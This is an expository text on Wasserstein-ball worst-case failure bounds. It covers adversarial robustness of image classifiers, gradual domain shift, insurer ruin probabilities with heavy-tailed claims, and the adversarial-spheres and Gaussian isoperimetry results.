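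Pydi and Jog's 2019 paper addresses a gap in this argument. The rule that sends each input to its worst nearby point may be too irregular to define a probability distribution, so they let the adversary choose destinations at random and prove the equality for that adversary. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022), Pydi and Jog return to the failure indicator and prove that the worst-case probability of A equals the nominal probability of an enlarged region, the union of all closed balls of radius ε centered on points of A. A fixed rule for moving inputs achieves this probability, so the adversary does not need to randomize or split inputs. They also show that for some irregular regions the enlarged region falls outside the standard class of sets with defined probabilities, and extend that class to include it.

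Boundary cases need more care at infinite order than at finite order. Suppose the drone fails only if it goes past the wall, so touching the wall is safe, and one test flight has a margin of exactly 0.1. An adversary with an infinite-order budget of 0.1 can move this flight to the wall but not past it. The flight's distance to failure is still 0.1, because there are failing points arbitrarily close to the wall, so counting flights with d(x) ≤ 0.1 would overstate the worst-case rate. At any finite order, the adversary can get arbitrarily close to the higher rate by moving slightly less probability slightly farther. This doesn't work at infinite order, where the budget limits how far any probability can move, however little of it is moved.

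*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* shows that these distinctions disappear when the nominal distribution has a density, because the points at distance exactly ε from A then have zero probability. This covers the drone example. A finite test set has no density, so the convention can matter. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) counts a tie between the correct label's score and another label's as an error, which makes the failure region closed if the scores vary continuously with the input. *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2021) instead studies an adversary whose moves must be strictly shorter than ε. The enlarged region is then open, so its probability is always defined.

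### Deliberate attacks

Infinite order is the usual model of an attacker who changes individual inputs and wants nobody to notice. A person can notice a large change to one photograph even if the attacker left a thousand others alone, so it makes sense to limit each change separately. A finite-order budget has no such limit. In the drone example, the order-1 adversary moves some flights by 16 times the budget and the order-2 adversary moves some by almost ten times, and changes that large could be easy to spot.

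The objection to infinite order is that an attacker may care about total effort or average distortion across many inputs, and would then pool the budget as a finite-order adversary does. *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025) trains classifiers against this behavior at order 2. The training attack uses a loss that is flat on misclassified images, so it uses none of the budget on them. On the CIFAR-10 image benchmark, measured accuracy is lower under order-2 attacks than under pointwise attacks with the same ε.

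Coordinating such an attack takes more information, because how far to move each image depends on all the others. The attacker needs to see the whole set, or at least know its distribution. Even in training, using the whole set takes a lot of computation, so Bai, He and colleagues estimate the average sensitivity of the loss from a random 10% of the training images, then give each batch a budget in proportion to its own sensitivity. An attacker who receives inputs one at a time and knows little about those still to come is weaker than the order-2 adversary.

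A guarantee at order 1 or 2 also covers the pointwise attacker with the same ε, because the balls are nested, but it may still be a poor target for training. Staib and Jegelka trained handwritten-digit classifiers against an order-2 adversary and several others, then tested them with pointwise attacks. The classifier trained against an iterative pointwise attack did best. They suggest that their order-2 training may not have found the best solution, or may have accepted more pointwise errors to resist the stronger adversary. When they raised the order from 2 to 7, the sizes of the perturbations to individual images during training clustered around the common budget of 0.1, as the theory predicts.

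### Gradual drift

Suppose a steady breeze pushes every drone 0.1 meters toward the wall. The failure rate rises to P(M ≤ 0.1), or 0.187%, which is exactly the infinite-order worst case. For this drift, the order-2 worst-case rate is 11 times too high and the order-1 rate is 46 times too high.

An experiment in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020) gives another reason to use infinite order for drift. In self-training, a classifier labels new data and then learns from those labels. This works well on handwritten digits whose rotation increases slowly from 0–5 degrees to 55–60 degrees, because each batch looks much like the one before. The experiment replaced this slow rotation with a changing mixture, in which another 5% of the digits switched from the small rotation to the large one at each of 20 steps. Self-training through these steps reached 33.5% accuracy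 on the strongly rotated digits, compared with 33.0% for going straight to them, a difference well within the variation between runs.

The order-1 distance doesn't distinguish these two kinds of change. If we measure distance by rotation angle, turning 5% of the digits by 55 degrees at each step moves the digits by an average of 2.75 degrees. Turning every digit by 2.75 degrees per step gives the same average and covers the same 55 degrees in 20 steps. At infinite order, the slow rotation still has a distance of 2.75 degrees per step, but the mixture has a distance of at least 50 degrees, because some digits have to jump the gap between 5 and 55 degrees.

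But infinite order is too strict for many ordinary kinds of drift. Suppose the drones become slightly less steady, so that the standard deviation of the margin rises from 1 to 1.1 while the mean stays at 3. The order-2 distance is 0.1 and the order-1 distance is 0.08, but the infinite-order distance is infinite because widening the distribution moves points in the tails arbitrarily far. The failure rate rises to 0.32%, well above the infinite-order worst case of 0.187% for a budget of 0.1.

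*Algorithms and Theory for Supervised Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) raises this objection for data with outliers, where a few extreme points can make the infinite-order distance unbounded even if the order-1 distance is small. It therefore limits the order-p distance between successive steps, for general p. *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Normalizing Flows* (2022) also uses general p, and notes that the 2020 work measured drift within each class by the infinite-order distance.

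Sampling error creates the same difficulty. A normal distribution is unbounded, so its infinite-order distance from any finite sample is infinite. A ball around the recorded flights can therefore contain the true distribution only if the order is finite. Staib and Jegelka use such a ball to protect against both sampling error and changes to individual inputs. If the true distribution is within ε₁ of the sample, a guarantee around the sample with budget ε₁ + ε₂ also covers changes of up to ε₂ to every input drawn from the true distribution.

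Order 2 is a natural choice when the analyst knows the standard deviation of an error. Adding independent sensor noise with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1 to the drone's margin moves each flight by a root-mean-square distance of 0.1, so the new distribution is within an order-2 budget of 0.1. The noise raises the failure rate only from 0.135% to 0.142%, far below the worst case of 2.14%, because it moves drones away from the wall as often as toward it, regardless of how close they already are.

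### Rare large changes

Order 1 allows a small fraction of inputs to change completely. Suppose we replace a fraction m of the inputs with others at a distance of at most D from the originals, and keep the rest. This is a transport plan with an average distance of at most mD, so the order-1 ball contains the new distribution whenever

mD ≤ ε.

At a general order p, the same plan gives a Wasserstein distance of at most m^(1/p)D. If 1% of inputs change and ε is 0.1, those inputs can each move up to 10 at order 1, 1 at order 2, and 0.1 at infinite order. The infinite-order limit stays at 0.1 however small the fraction of inputs that change.

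Suppose a navigation fault affects flights at random and steers each affected drone straight into the wall. The average distance to the wall is 3 meters, so an order-1 budget of 0.1 covers a fault that affects 3.3% of flights, which brings the failure rate to about 3.5%. The average *squared* distance is 10, so an order-2 budget of 0.1 covers the fault only if it affects at most 0.1% of flights, and an infinite-order budget of 0.1 does not cover it at all.

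The order-1 worst case is 8.5% rather than 3.5% because the adversary picks the flights nearest the wall, while the fault occurs at random. The order-1 bound is therefore safe but pessimistic for accidents unrelated to the margin. It can be much more pessimistic when failures are very rare, as they are in insurance.

The order-1 distance also includes movement that has no effect on safety. If a fault sends one drone in a thousand a kilometer off course, away from the wall, the average distance moved is 1 meter, which is ten times the budget even though the fault causes no collisions.

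An analyst who knows roughly how often large changes happen, but not how large they are, may do better with two limits. *When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on safe planning, uses a Lévy–Prokhorov ball, which lets every input move by up to ε and a fraction ρ of the probability move any distance. Setting ρ = 0 gives the infinite-order ball, which Kuhn and colleagues describe the same way in their 2024 survey, using a transport cost of 1 for any move longer than the radius and 0 otherwise. With a positive ρ, the worst-case failure rate is P(d(X) ≤ ε) + ρ, up to a maximum of 1, because the adversary moves every input within ε of failure into the failure region and then uses ρ on inputs farther away. For the drone, ε = 0.1 and ρ = 1% give a worst-case rate of 1.19%. But the analyst has to estimate a second number, and the bound can never fall below ρ, however far away the failure region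 is.

### Converting a budget from one order to another

At order 1, ε limits the average move, while at infinite order it limits the longest move. Comparing one system's failure rate at order 1 with another's at infinite order is therefore a poor way to judge which is safer, even if ε = 0.1 for both.

One way to convert is to find the budgets that produce the same worst-case failure rate. Choose a threshold distance t. The matching budget at a finite order p is (E[d(X)^p; d(X) ≤ t])^(1/p), and at infinite order it is t itself. For the drone, this gives:

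| Worst-case failure rate | Budget at order 1 | Budget at order 2 | Budget at infinite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19% | 0.000027 | 0.0014 | 0.10 |
| 2.14% | 0.013 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| 8.51% | 0.10 | 0.36 | 1.63 |

No single factor converts a budget of one order into a budget of another. The infinite-order budget is about 3,700 times the order-1 budget in the top row of the table and 16 times in the bottom row. The factors also depend on how the distances to failure are distributed, so each system needs its own table.

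An analyst can also start from an actual shift and measure it at each order. A shift within ε at infinite order is within ε at every finite order. Bounding a higher-order distance from a lower-order one requires a limit on how far inputs can move. If no two inputs are more than L apart, then squared distances are at most L times the distances, so W₂ ≤ √(L·W₁). With L = 10, an order-1 distance of 0.1 guarantees only that the order-2 distance is at most 1. No such formula limits the infinite-order distance to less than L, because an arbitrarily small fraction of inputs can move the full distance.

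Papers can define the budget differently even at the same order. Pydi and Jog's 2019 paper gives each class of a labeled dataset its own budget, while Le and colleagues use a single budget for the whole dataset. With two equally common classes and an order-1 budget of 0.1, a single budget lets the adversary leave one class unchanged and move inputs in the other by an average of 0.2, while separate budgets limit the average to 0.1 in each class. At infinite order the two conventions agree because each input has its own limit.

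The order of the distance and the norm that measures changes to a single input are separate choices, and a budget defines a specific set of shifts only when both are given. Bai, Jiang and colleagues give a rough conversion between norms for CIFAR-10 images, which consist of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Changing a third of those numbers by 4/255 each is a change of 4/255 in the maximum norm, which records only the largest change to any number, and of √1024 × 4/255, or about 0.5, in the Euclidean norm.

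## An insurer's ruin: rare events under a transport budget

The drone in the last example hits the wall on about one flight in 740. Many systems have to fail far less often, and for them a small mistake in the assumed distribution can change the failure rate by many orders of magnitude. Blanchet and Murthy's first application is such a problem, the probability that an insurer runs out of money before a fixed date.

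### The reserve and its Brownian approximation

An insurer starts with capital u, collects premiums at a steady rate and pays claims as they arrive. In the Cramér–Lundberg model, a classic model of this process, claims arrive at random at an average rate ν. Their sizes are independent draws from one distribution, with mean m₁ and mean square m₂. The reserve at time s is

R(s) = u + (1 + θ)νm₁s − (total claims up to time s).

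The *safety loading* θ is the margin by which premiums exceed average claims. Ruin occurs if the reserve falls to zero or below at any time up to a horizon T.

No simple method gives the ruin probability over a finite horizon, and an insurer that covers something like extreme weather may have too few claims to know their distribution. A common shortcut replaces the random part of the claims with Brownian motion, B(s), a continuous random path whose changes over any period are normally distributed:

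R_B(s) = u + θνm₁s − √(νm₂) B(s).

This version needs only m₁ and m₂, and its ruin probability has a closed form. But Brownian paths have no jumps, so the reserve drains gradually and no single claim can take a large part of it at once.

Blanchet and Murthy use the Brownian model as the nominal distribution P and look for the highest ruin probability among all processes within a transport budget. A Kullback-Leibler ball around the Brownian model would be useless here, because it contains only processes with continuous paths and the same volatility. *Model Risk Measurement under Wasserstein Distance* (Feng and Schlögl, 2019) describes the same limitation in finance. Shortly before an option expires, a Kullback-Leibler ball around the standard diffusion model allows almost no extra volatility, although option buyers pay a premium at short maturities, when fear of sudden jumps matters most.

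### The distance to ruin

Each input is now a whole path of the reserve, and the failure region A contains every path that touches zero. Blanchet and Murthy measure the distance between two paths with the Skorokhod J₁ metric, which is roughly the largest gap between them at any moment after small shifts in timing to line them up. The shifts also count toward the distance. Without them, two paths would be 50 apart even if their only difference was that a claim of 50 arrived a minute later in one.

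A path's distance to failure is its lowest value. Suppose the reserve's lowest value is 30. Lowering the whole path by 30 makes it touch zero, so the distance is at most 30. No smaller change is enough, because when a changed path touches zero, it is at least 30 below every value of the original path, and shifting the timing does not alter those values.

By the duality theorem, the worst-case ruin probability is the nominal probability that the lowest point is no higher than the threshold distance t. A path that starts at u and dips to t is the same as a path that starts at u − t and dips to zero, only higher by t. So

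worst-case ruin probability with capital u = Brownian ruin probability with capital u − t.

### What the worst case adds

In the numerical example, the horizon is 100, one claim arrives per unit of time on average, the safety loading is 0.1 and the order is 2. The claims follow a Pareto distribution, in which a claim exceeds x with probability x^(−2.2) for x above 1. Their mean is 1.83 and their mean square is 11. The method estimates m₁, m₂ and the budget from a sample of claims, without using the Pareto distribution itself.

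For comparison, Blanchet and Murthy use a large-deviations formula whose ratio to the true ruin probability approaches 1 as capital grows. The Brownian and reference columns below follow from the ratios they report.

| Starting capital | Brownian ruin probability | Reduced capital, u − t | Worst-case ruin probability | Reference value | Worst case ÷ reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.2% | 28.23 | 22.9% | 1.6% | 14.7 |
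| 100 | 0.043% | 50.78 | 4.9% | 0.40% | 12.3 |
| 150 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 62.76 | 1.8% | 0.17% | 10.7 |
| 200 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 69.40 | 1.0% | 0.094% | 10.8 |
| 250 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 74.29 | 0.65% | 0.059% | 11.0 |

At a capital of 250, the Brownian estimate is about 10⁻¹² times the reference value, while the worst-case probability is 11 times the reference value. The Brownian reserve has a standard deviation of about 33 at the horizon, so ruin requires a fall of roughly eight standard deviations. With Pareto claims, one very large claim can cause ruin. The insurer expects 100 claims, and each has a probability of 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ of exceeding 250. That gives a 0.053% chance of a claim larger than the starting capital, which accounts for most of the reference value.

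The worst-case distribution, by contrast, lowers each of the 0.65% of Brownian paths that come closest to ruin, from start to finish, by up to 176. The bound is still useful because it covers every process in the ball, including the one with Pareto claims if the budget is large enough.

The steady ratio of about 11 calls for some caution because Blanchet and Murthy do not give the budget, and the reduced capitals in the table do not all fit a single value. If the budget that fits the row for 100 applied to every row, the worst-case probability at 250 would be about 0.3%, five times the reference. The bound would still have roughly the right order of magnitude.

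An insurer could use these figures to set its capital. It needs about 200 to keep the worst-case ruin probability below 1%. Blanchet and Murthy put the Brownian requirement at about 60, but the Brownian ruin probability in their table is still 1.02% at 69.40, which implies a requirement of nearly 70. Either way, the worst case requires roughly three times as much capital. Blanchet and Murthy compare this ratio with the "hysteria factor" of 3 or 4 by which insurers commonly raise premiums or capital when they do not trust a model.

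At a 1% tolerance, though, the Brownian model is not badly wrong. Interpolating between the first two rows suggests that a capital of about 63 would bring the reference value down to 1%, although the reference formula is least reliable when capital is small. The Brownian model becomes dangerous at stricter tolerances. It gives a ruin probability of 0.1% at a capital of about 92, where the reference value is still almost 0.5%.

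Under the Brownian model, an insurer with little capital can reach the 1% target by charging a higher safety loading on its premiums, but in the worst-case calculation it also needs a minimum amount of capital, however high the loading. Blanchet and Murthy note that this requirement fits markets with heavy-tailed claims, where a few large claims can arrive before the insurer has collected enough premiums to pay them.

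An insurer can also buy reinsurance. In a related example, Blanchet and Murthy find the share of each claim that the insurer should keep to minimize its expected largest loss. The share is 66% under the Brownian model and falls to 42% when they allow for the worst case.

### When failure is far from nearly every input

As capital increases from 150 to 250, the Brownian ruin probability falls by a factor of more than 10⁸, while the worst-case probability falls by a factor of only 3. The same thing happens in any system whose inputs are nearly all far from failure.

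Like the drone's navigation fault, an adversary could pick inputs at random and move them to failure. A budget of ε is enough for a share of

ε^p / E[d(X)^p],

up to a maximum of 1. The worst-case failure rate is at least this high, however small the nominal rate is. If nearly all inputs are at about the same distance L from failure, the expression is roughly (ε/L)^p. An adversary who picks the nearest inputs does better, but not by much when the spread of distances is small compared with L.

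Suppose the drone's average distance from the wall is 10 meters instead of 3, with the same standard deviation of 1 meter. At order 2 with a budget of 0.1, (ε/L)^p is 0.01% and the exact worst-case rate is 0.025%, while the nominal rate is 8 × 10⁻²⁴. Doubling the average distance to 20 meters lowers the nominal rate to 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹, but the worst-case rate falls only to 0.004%. This agrees with the bound of about ε²/r² that Ahn and colleagues proved for normally distributed inputs.

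A tiny nominal failure rate therefore gives almost no protection against this kind of shift. A designer can lower the worst-case rate by moving failure farther from the inputs or by justifying a smaller budget. At order 2, halving the budget has about the same effect as doubling the distance.

### How fast the worst-case tail decays

Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, prove a precise version of this for a single positive quantity, such as the size of an insurance claim. Failure means exceeding a level x, and they study how the worst-case probability of failure changes as x grows. They use the order-1 distance but measure a move from y to z by |y^k − z^k| for some power k of at least 1. For long moves, k has the same effect as the order p, because moving probability from an ordinary value to a very high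 level x uses about x^k of the transport budget per unit of probability.

They assume that the nominal tail decays like x^(−β), with β larger than k. The worst-case probability of exceeding x then approaches

δ / x^k,

where δ is the budget. The nominal exponent β has dropped out. A nominal model with exponent 3 and one with exponent 30 have the same worst-case tail if k and δ are the same. Birghila and colleagues explain that even a very small Wasserstein ball contains distributions whose tails decay at very different speeds, since moving a tiny amount of probability a long way uses little of the budget.

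This helps explain why the bound did so well in the ruin example. With a fixed order-2 budget, the worst-case probability eventually falls as the capital to the power −2, while the true ruin probability falls as the capital to the power −2.2, so doubling the capital raises the ratio between them by only about 15%. At order 1, the worst-case probability would fall as the capital to the power −1, and doubling the capital would more than double the ratio. An order-3 ball could not contain the true process, because Pareto claims with exponent 2.2 have an infinite third moment and are therefore infinitely far from the Brownian model at that order. The close match is partly luck, because the analyst has to choose the order without knowing the exponent.

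Birghila and colleagues also work out the worst-case tails for divergences, and these tails do depend on the nominal tail. With the chi-squared divergence, the worst-case exponent is half the nominal one. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the worst-case probability falls in proportion to 1/log x, so squaring the level x only halves it. A divergence ball around a heavy-tailed model can therefore be much more pessimistic about extreme events than a Wasserstein ball.

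### Are these bounds too pessimistic?

*The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) raises a strong objection to Wasserstein balls for very rare failures. Every such ball contains distributions with tails about as heavy as those of a Pareto distribution with exponent just above p. As the required reliability approaches 100%, decisions that protect against the whole ball become exponentially more expensive than ordinary ones if the nominal distribution is light-tailed, and polynomially more expensive if it is heavy-tailed.

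Tightening the insurer's tolerance for ruin from 1% to 0.01% raises the required capital from about 70 to about 112 under the Brownian model, and from about 200 to well over 1,000 under the order-2 worst case. If the Brownian model were correct, nearly all of that extra capital would be unnecessary.

But the light-tailed Brownian model was wrong in this example, because the claims were heavy-tailed. At a capital of 250, Blanchet and Murthy's bound overstated the ruin probability by a factor of about 11, which an insurer can survive, while the Brownian model understated it by a factor of about a trillion.

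This reply works only when the light tail is in doubt. If each policy has a firm payout limit and the number of policies is small, the total loss has a ceiling, and the analyst should exclude larger losses from the ball because they cannot happen. Here the light tail comes only from a convenient approximation, so it deserves much less trust.

Starting from a heavy-tailed model can also make the bound less pessimistic. Birghila and colleagues fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest values among 2,167 Danish fire insurance claims from 1980 to 1990 and estimated a tail exponent of 2.03. They used k = 1.5 and an estimated budget of 3.2. The worst-case tail was heavier than the fitted one, but only slightly more conservative than the fitted model's 95% confidence interval. Changing k made little difference to the bounds, and Birghila and colleagues concluded that an accurate budget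 matters more.

### Estimating the budget from claims

To estimate the budget, Blanchet and Murthy build a *coupling*, a simulation that generates a Brownian path and a claims path from the same random numbers so that the two stay close. A coupling is a transport plan, so its average cost gives a valid budget. They use a method that Davar Khoshnevisan published in 1993:

1. Simulate a Brownian path until it has fallen from its highest point since the last claim by the size of the next claim in the data.
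2. Record the claim and continue from there.
3. Adjust the clock so that claims arrive at the right average rate. The recorded claims, less their average, then form a path with the same distribution as the claims process.
4. Measure the squared distance between the two paths, repeat the simulation many times, and set the budget from a confidence interval for the average.

A suboptimal coupling is safe because it makes the budget too large. Heavy-tailed claims, however, are likely to make the budget too small, which is unsafe. The confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, which requires the squared distance between the two paths to have finite variance. A continuous path cannot follow a jump, so a claim of size X leaves the paths at least X/2 apart. The squared distance therefore has finite variance only if the claims have a finite fourth moment, which Pareto claims with exponent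 2.2 lack.

Claims above 100 account for 40% of the mean square of this Pareto distribution, but a record of 1,000 claims has only about a 4% chance of containing one. Without one, the estimates of m₂ and the budget will usually be too low, and the true process may lie outside the ball. The Danish estimate has a similar weakness, because Birghila and colleagues set the budget to the distance between the fitted distribution and the recorded claims. If the record contains no extreme claims, that distance doesn't reflect how large they might be.

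The coupling also assumes that claims are independent and arrive at a constant average rate. A storm that damages a thousand houses on the same day breaks this assumption, and the simulated distance will not reflect it.

In *Optimal Transport in Risk Analysis*, Blanchet allows the budget to be based on expert knowledge as well as data. Blanchet and Murthy suggest finding the budget that would have justified each capital requirement an insurer and its regulator agreed on in past negotiations, then taking a suitable quantile of those budgets. This shows how much caution the two sides have accepted before, which may have little to do with how wrong the model is.

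Even a good estimate from past claims covers only the gap between the Brownian model and the process that produced those claims. If the climate or rebuilding costs later change, the insurer has to add a separate allowance for that shift.

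## Two spheres in 500 dimensions: rare failures that lie close to most inputs

The insurer's ruin was rare because nearly every path of its reserve stayed far from zero. In high-dimensional spaces, failures can be just as rare and still lie close to most inputs. This matters for testing because a tester can estimate the failure rate by drawing samples, but that rate doesn't determine how far inputs are from failure. Measuring those distances requires a separate search for the failure nearest to each input, which is much more work.

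### The two-spheres experiment

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), better known as "Adversarial Spheres", Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied a problem with a simple exact solution. Half the inputs are random points on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, and the other half are on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same center. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on, and checking whether the point's length exceeds 1.15 always gives the right answer.

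They trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points. It made no errors on 10 million fresh points from each sphere. They then searched for errors by starting from random points on the inner sphere and moving each one in small steps that raised the network's loss. After every step they put the point back on the sphere, so its correct label never changed. The errors they found were on average 0.18 from the starting points. Two random points on this sphere are typically about 1.41 apart, and the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

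The result is more informative because the search stays on the sphere. The two spheres are only 0.3 apart, so an adversary who could leave the sphere would need to move a point only 0.15 to change the answer of even the perfect classifier.

A simpler network shows how such errors can be rare. It rotates the input, squares the 500 coordinates, multiplies each square by a learned coefficient and checks whether the sum exceeds 1. It is right everywhere only if every coefficient is between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, most of the coefficients were outside this range. A random point has its length spread over all the coordinates, so the mistakes average out, but a point that lies mostly along one coordinate with a wrong coefficient is misclassified. The paper gives two versions, one with 325 wrong coefficients and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, and one with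 394 wrong coefficients and an estimated rate of 10⁻¹¹. When the network trained on unlimited fresh points, it learned all 500 coefficients correctly.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that if any classifier misclassifies a share q of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − q)/√n. In 500 dimensions, this limit is 0.10 at an error rate of 1%. They trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data, and the distances were close to the limit when the error rates were high enough to measure.

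The network that made no errors on 10 million points from the inner sphere has an error rate there below 3 × 10⁻⁷, with 95% confidence. At exactly that rate, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most 0.22. Any classifier would need an error rate below about 10⁻¹⁵ to double the average distance from 0.18 to 0.36.

Later work has not refuted the theorem but has questioned how much it explains. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that classifies the two spheres almost perfectly even under attack, so the difficulty lies in learning a robust classifier rather than in the spheres themselves. *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann, 2021) examines a related failure, in which a trained network misclassifies the projection of every training point onto the other sphere. It traces the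 failure to the network's reliance on a point's direction instead of its length. A larger bias, the constant that the network adds to its output, removed the problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, restates the sphere bound and concludes that the bound alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

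The sphere theorem has a cleaner counterpart for Gaussian inputs. Suppose the nominal distribution is normal with standard deviation σ in every direction, and the nominal failure rate is q. Then for every distance t ≥ 0,

P(d(X) ≤ t) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + t/σ),

with equality when the failure region is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) uses the inequality in this form. According to *Robust dimension free isoperimetry in Gaussian space* (2012), Sudakov and Tsirelson proved it first and Borell proved it independently.

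The equality for half-spaces follows from the same calculation as for the drone's wall. The boundary of a half-space with probability q is −Φ⁻¹(q) standard deviations from the mean, and enlarging the half-space by t brings the boundary t/σ standard deviations closer. The hard part of the theorem is showing that no other region with the same initial probability gains probability more slowly as it is enlarged. For example, if q is 10⁻⁶, enlarging a half-space by 4.75σ raises its probability to 50%. If the same 10⁻⁶ is split equally between two half-spaces on opposite sides of the mean, enlarging both by 4.75σ raises their total probability to 89%.

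| Nominal failure rate | At least half of inputs are within | At least 99% of inputs are within |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33σ | 4.65σ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.75σ | 7.08σ |
| 10⁻¹² | 7.03σ | 9.36σ |

Making failures a million times rarer, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², raises the limit on the median distance by less than half.

The number of dimensions, n, determines how large 4.75σ is relative to a typical input's distance from the mean, even though n does not appear in the inequality. That distance is about σ√n, because its square is a sum of n terms that average σ² each. In one dimension, 4.75σ is a very large change. In 500 dimensions, it is about a fifth of the typical distance, which is about 22σ. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, it is about a twelfth.

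The two-spheres result is nearly a special case. Each coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere in n dimensions is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√n, which is 0.045 when n = 500, so the average distance of 0.18 is about 4 standard deviations.

The inequality is weaker for data that vary more in some directions than in others. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) prove in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓₚ-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* that for Euclidean distance, σ becomes the standard deviation in the direction of greatest variation. The failure region can then lie far from most inputs along that direction.

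### A lower bound on the worst-case failure rate

For Gaussian inputs, the inequality gives a lower bound on the worst-case failure rate in terms of the nominal rate. At every distance t, at least as many inputs lie within t of the failure region as within t of a half-space with the same nominal rate. Shorter distances to failure never lower the worst-case rate, so a half-space has the lowest worst-case rate of any failure region with that nominal rate, for every Wasserstein order and budget.

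The drone's worst-case rates are therefore the lowest possible for any system with the same nominal failure rate and Gaussian inputs of standard deviation 1, in any number of dimensions.

Repeating the drone calculation for q = 10⁻⁶ and a budget of 0.1σ gives lower bounds of 3.9% at order 1, 0.33% at order 2 and 0.00016% at infinite order. At order 2, a system that fails on one in a million inputs can fail on at least about one in 300 after a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation.

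### Why a low failure rate gives no upper bound

Inputs can be close to failure even when the nominal failure rate is low. Suppose a system with Gaussian inputs fails only when the first coordinate is an exact multiple of 0.2σ. The failure region is then a stack of infinitely thin sheets with zero probability, but every input is within 0.1σ of a sheet. With a budget of 0.1σ, the worst-case failure rate is 100% at every Wasserstein order. Giving the sheets a little thickness makes the nominal rate positive but still as small as we like.

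A tester who finds no failures, even in 20 million samples, therefore can't tell from this whether most inputs are close to failure or far from it. If the tester does find failures, the nominal rate is above zero, and for Gaussian inputs the inequality then limits how far most inputs can be from failure.

In real data, a rarer set can be closer to inputs on average, even without such an artificial region. Gilmer and colleagues compared two half-spaces in the space of images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. One lay along the direction in which the images vary most and contained 1% of them. The average distance to it was 6.59. The other lay along a direction in which the images hardly vary and contained only 0.01% of them, but the average distance to it was 0.084. For a trained network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to the nearest error was 1.3.

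### Errors under noise

Images do not follow a Gaussian distribution, but a tester can create one by adding Gaussian noise to a single image. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) used this method to compare error rates with distances to failure in real classifiers. It assumed that a noisy image keeps the correct label of the original.

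If the boundary of the failure region near an image is flat, the error rate under noise determines the distance from the image to the nearest error. Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image causes errors 1% of the time. The nearest error is then 0.23 away, while a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, because most of the noise is in directions that don't lead toward the boundary. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already shown that for linear classifiers, the ratio of robustness to random noise to robustness to adversarial perturbations grows with the square root of the number of dimensions.

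For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time, then used an attack to look for the nearest error. On CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, most of the distances found by the attack were close to those expected from the noise level if the error boundary were flat. The largest departure came from a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist attacks, whose errors were farther away than expected.

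They also measured distances from the noisy copies, where the isoperimetric inequality holds for any boundary shape. For all five classifiers, the median distance was close to the maximum the inequality allows. The classifiers' failure regions therefore did not resemble a stack of thin sheets at this scale.

This finding is about particular classifiers and has exceptions. An MNIST classifier trained to resist attacks withstood small changes better but did no better in noise. With noise added, one ImageNet photograph of a panda was classified as "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. If the boundary were flat, the nearest image with that label would be 0.246 away, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack allowed to produce any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

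The inequality also provides a check on defenses, because a classifier cannot greatly increase the median distance from noisy images to failure without making fewer errors in noise. Ford and colleagues tested several published defenses that had appeared to work only because they disrupted the attacker's search, and none improved performance in noise.

Random noise is much less effective at finding nearby failures. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart and found successful attacks on about 90% of test images in the median pair. For each of these images, they drew 2,000 random changes of up to five times the attack's length. At least one change caused an error for only 2.6% of the images. With changes of up to ten times the attack's length, the figure rose to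 41%. For an ImageNet classifier whose inputs have 150,528 dimensions, it was just 2.5% at ten times the length.

The 41% is much higher than it would be if the boundary were flat. Sutton and colleagues prove a bound under which each random change of that size has at most a one-in-ten-million chance of crossing a flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions, so even 2,000 of them would almost never produce a crossing. Either the boundary bends toward the image in other directions, or the attack missed nearer errors.

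### How far real images share this geometry

Noise around one image is Gaussian by construction, but a test set is a sample of many different images. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested whether a nominal error rate forces most of these images to be close to an error. They looked for the region of image space that contains at least a fixed share of the images, such as 5%, and gains the fewest when enlarged.

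On CIFAR-10, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a region that grew from 5.94% of test images to 18.13% when every number in an image could change by up to 8/255. A classifier that erred exactly on this region would have a pointwise robust failure rate of 18.13%. By comparison, a classifier that Madry and colleagues trained to resist attacks had a nominal error rate of 12.70% and failed on 52.96% of images under attack. When Mahloujifar and colleagues looked for a region with a similar nominal rate, the one they found grew only from 14.22% to 29.21%. They concluded that the geometry of the data could not be the only reason for the trained classifier's errors.

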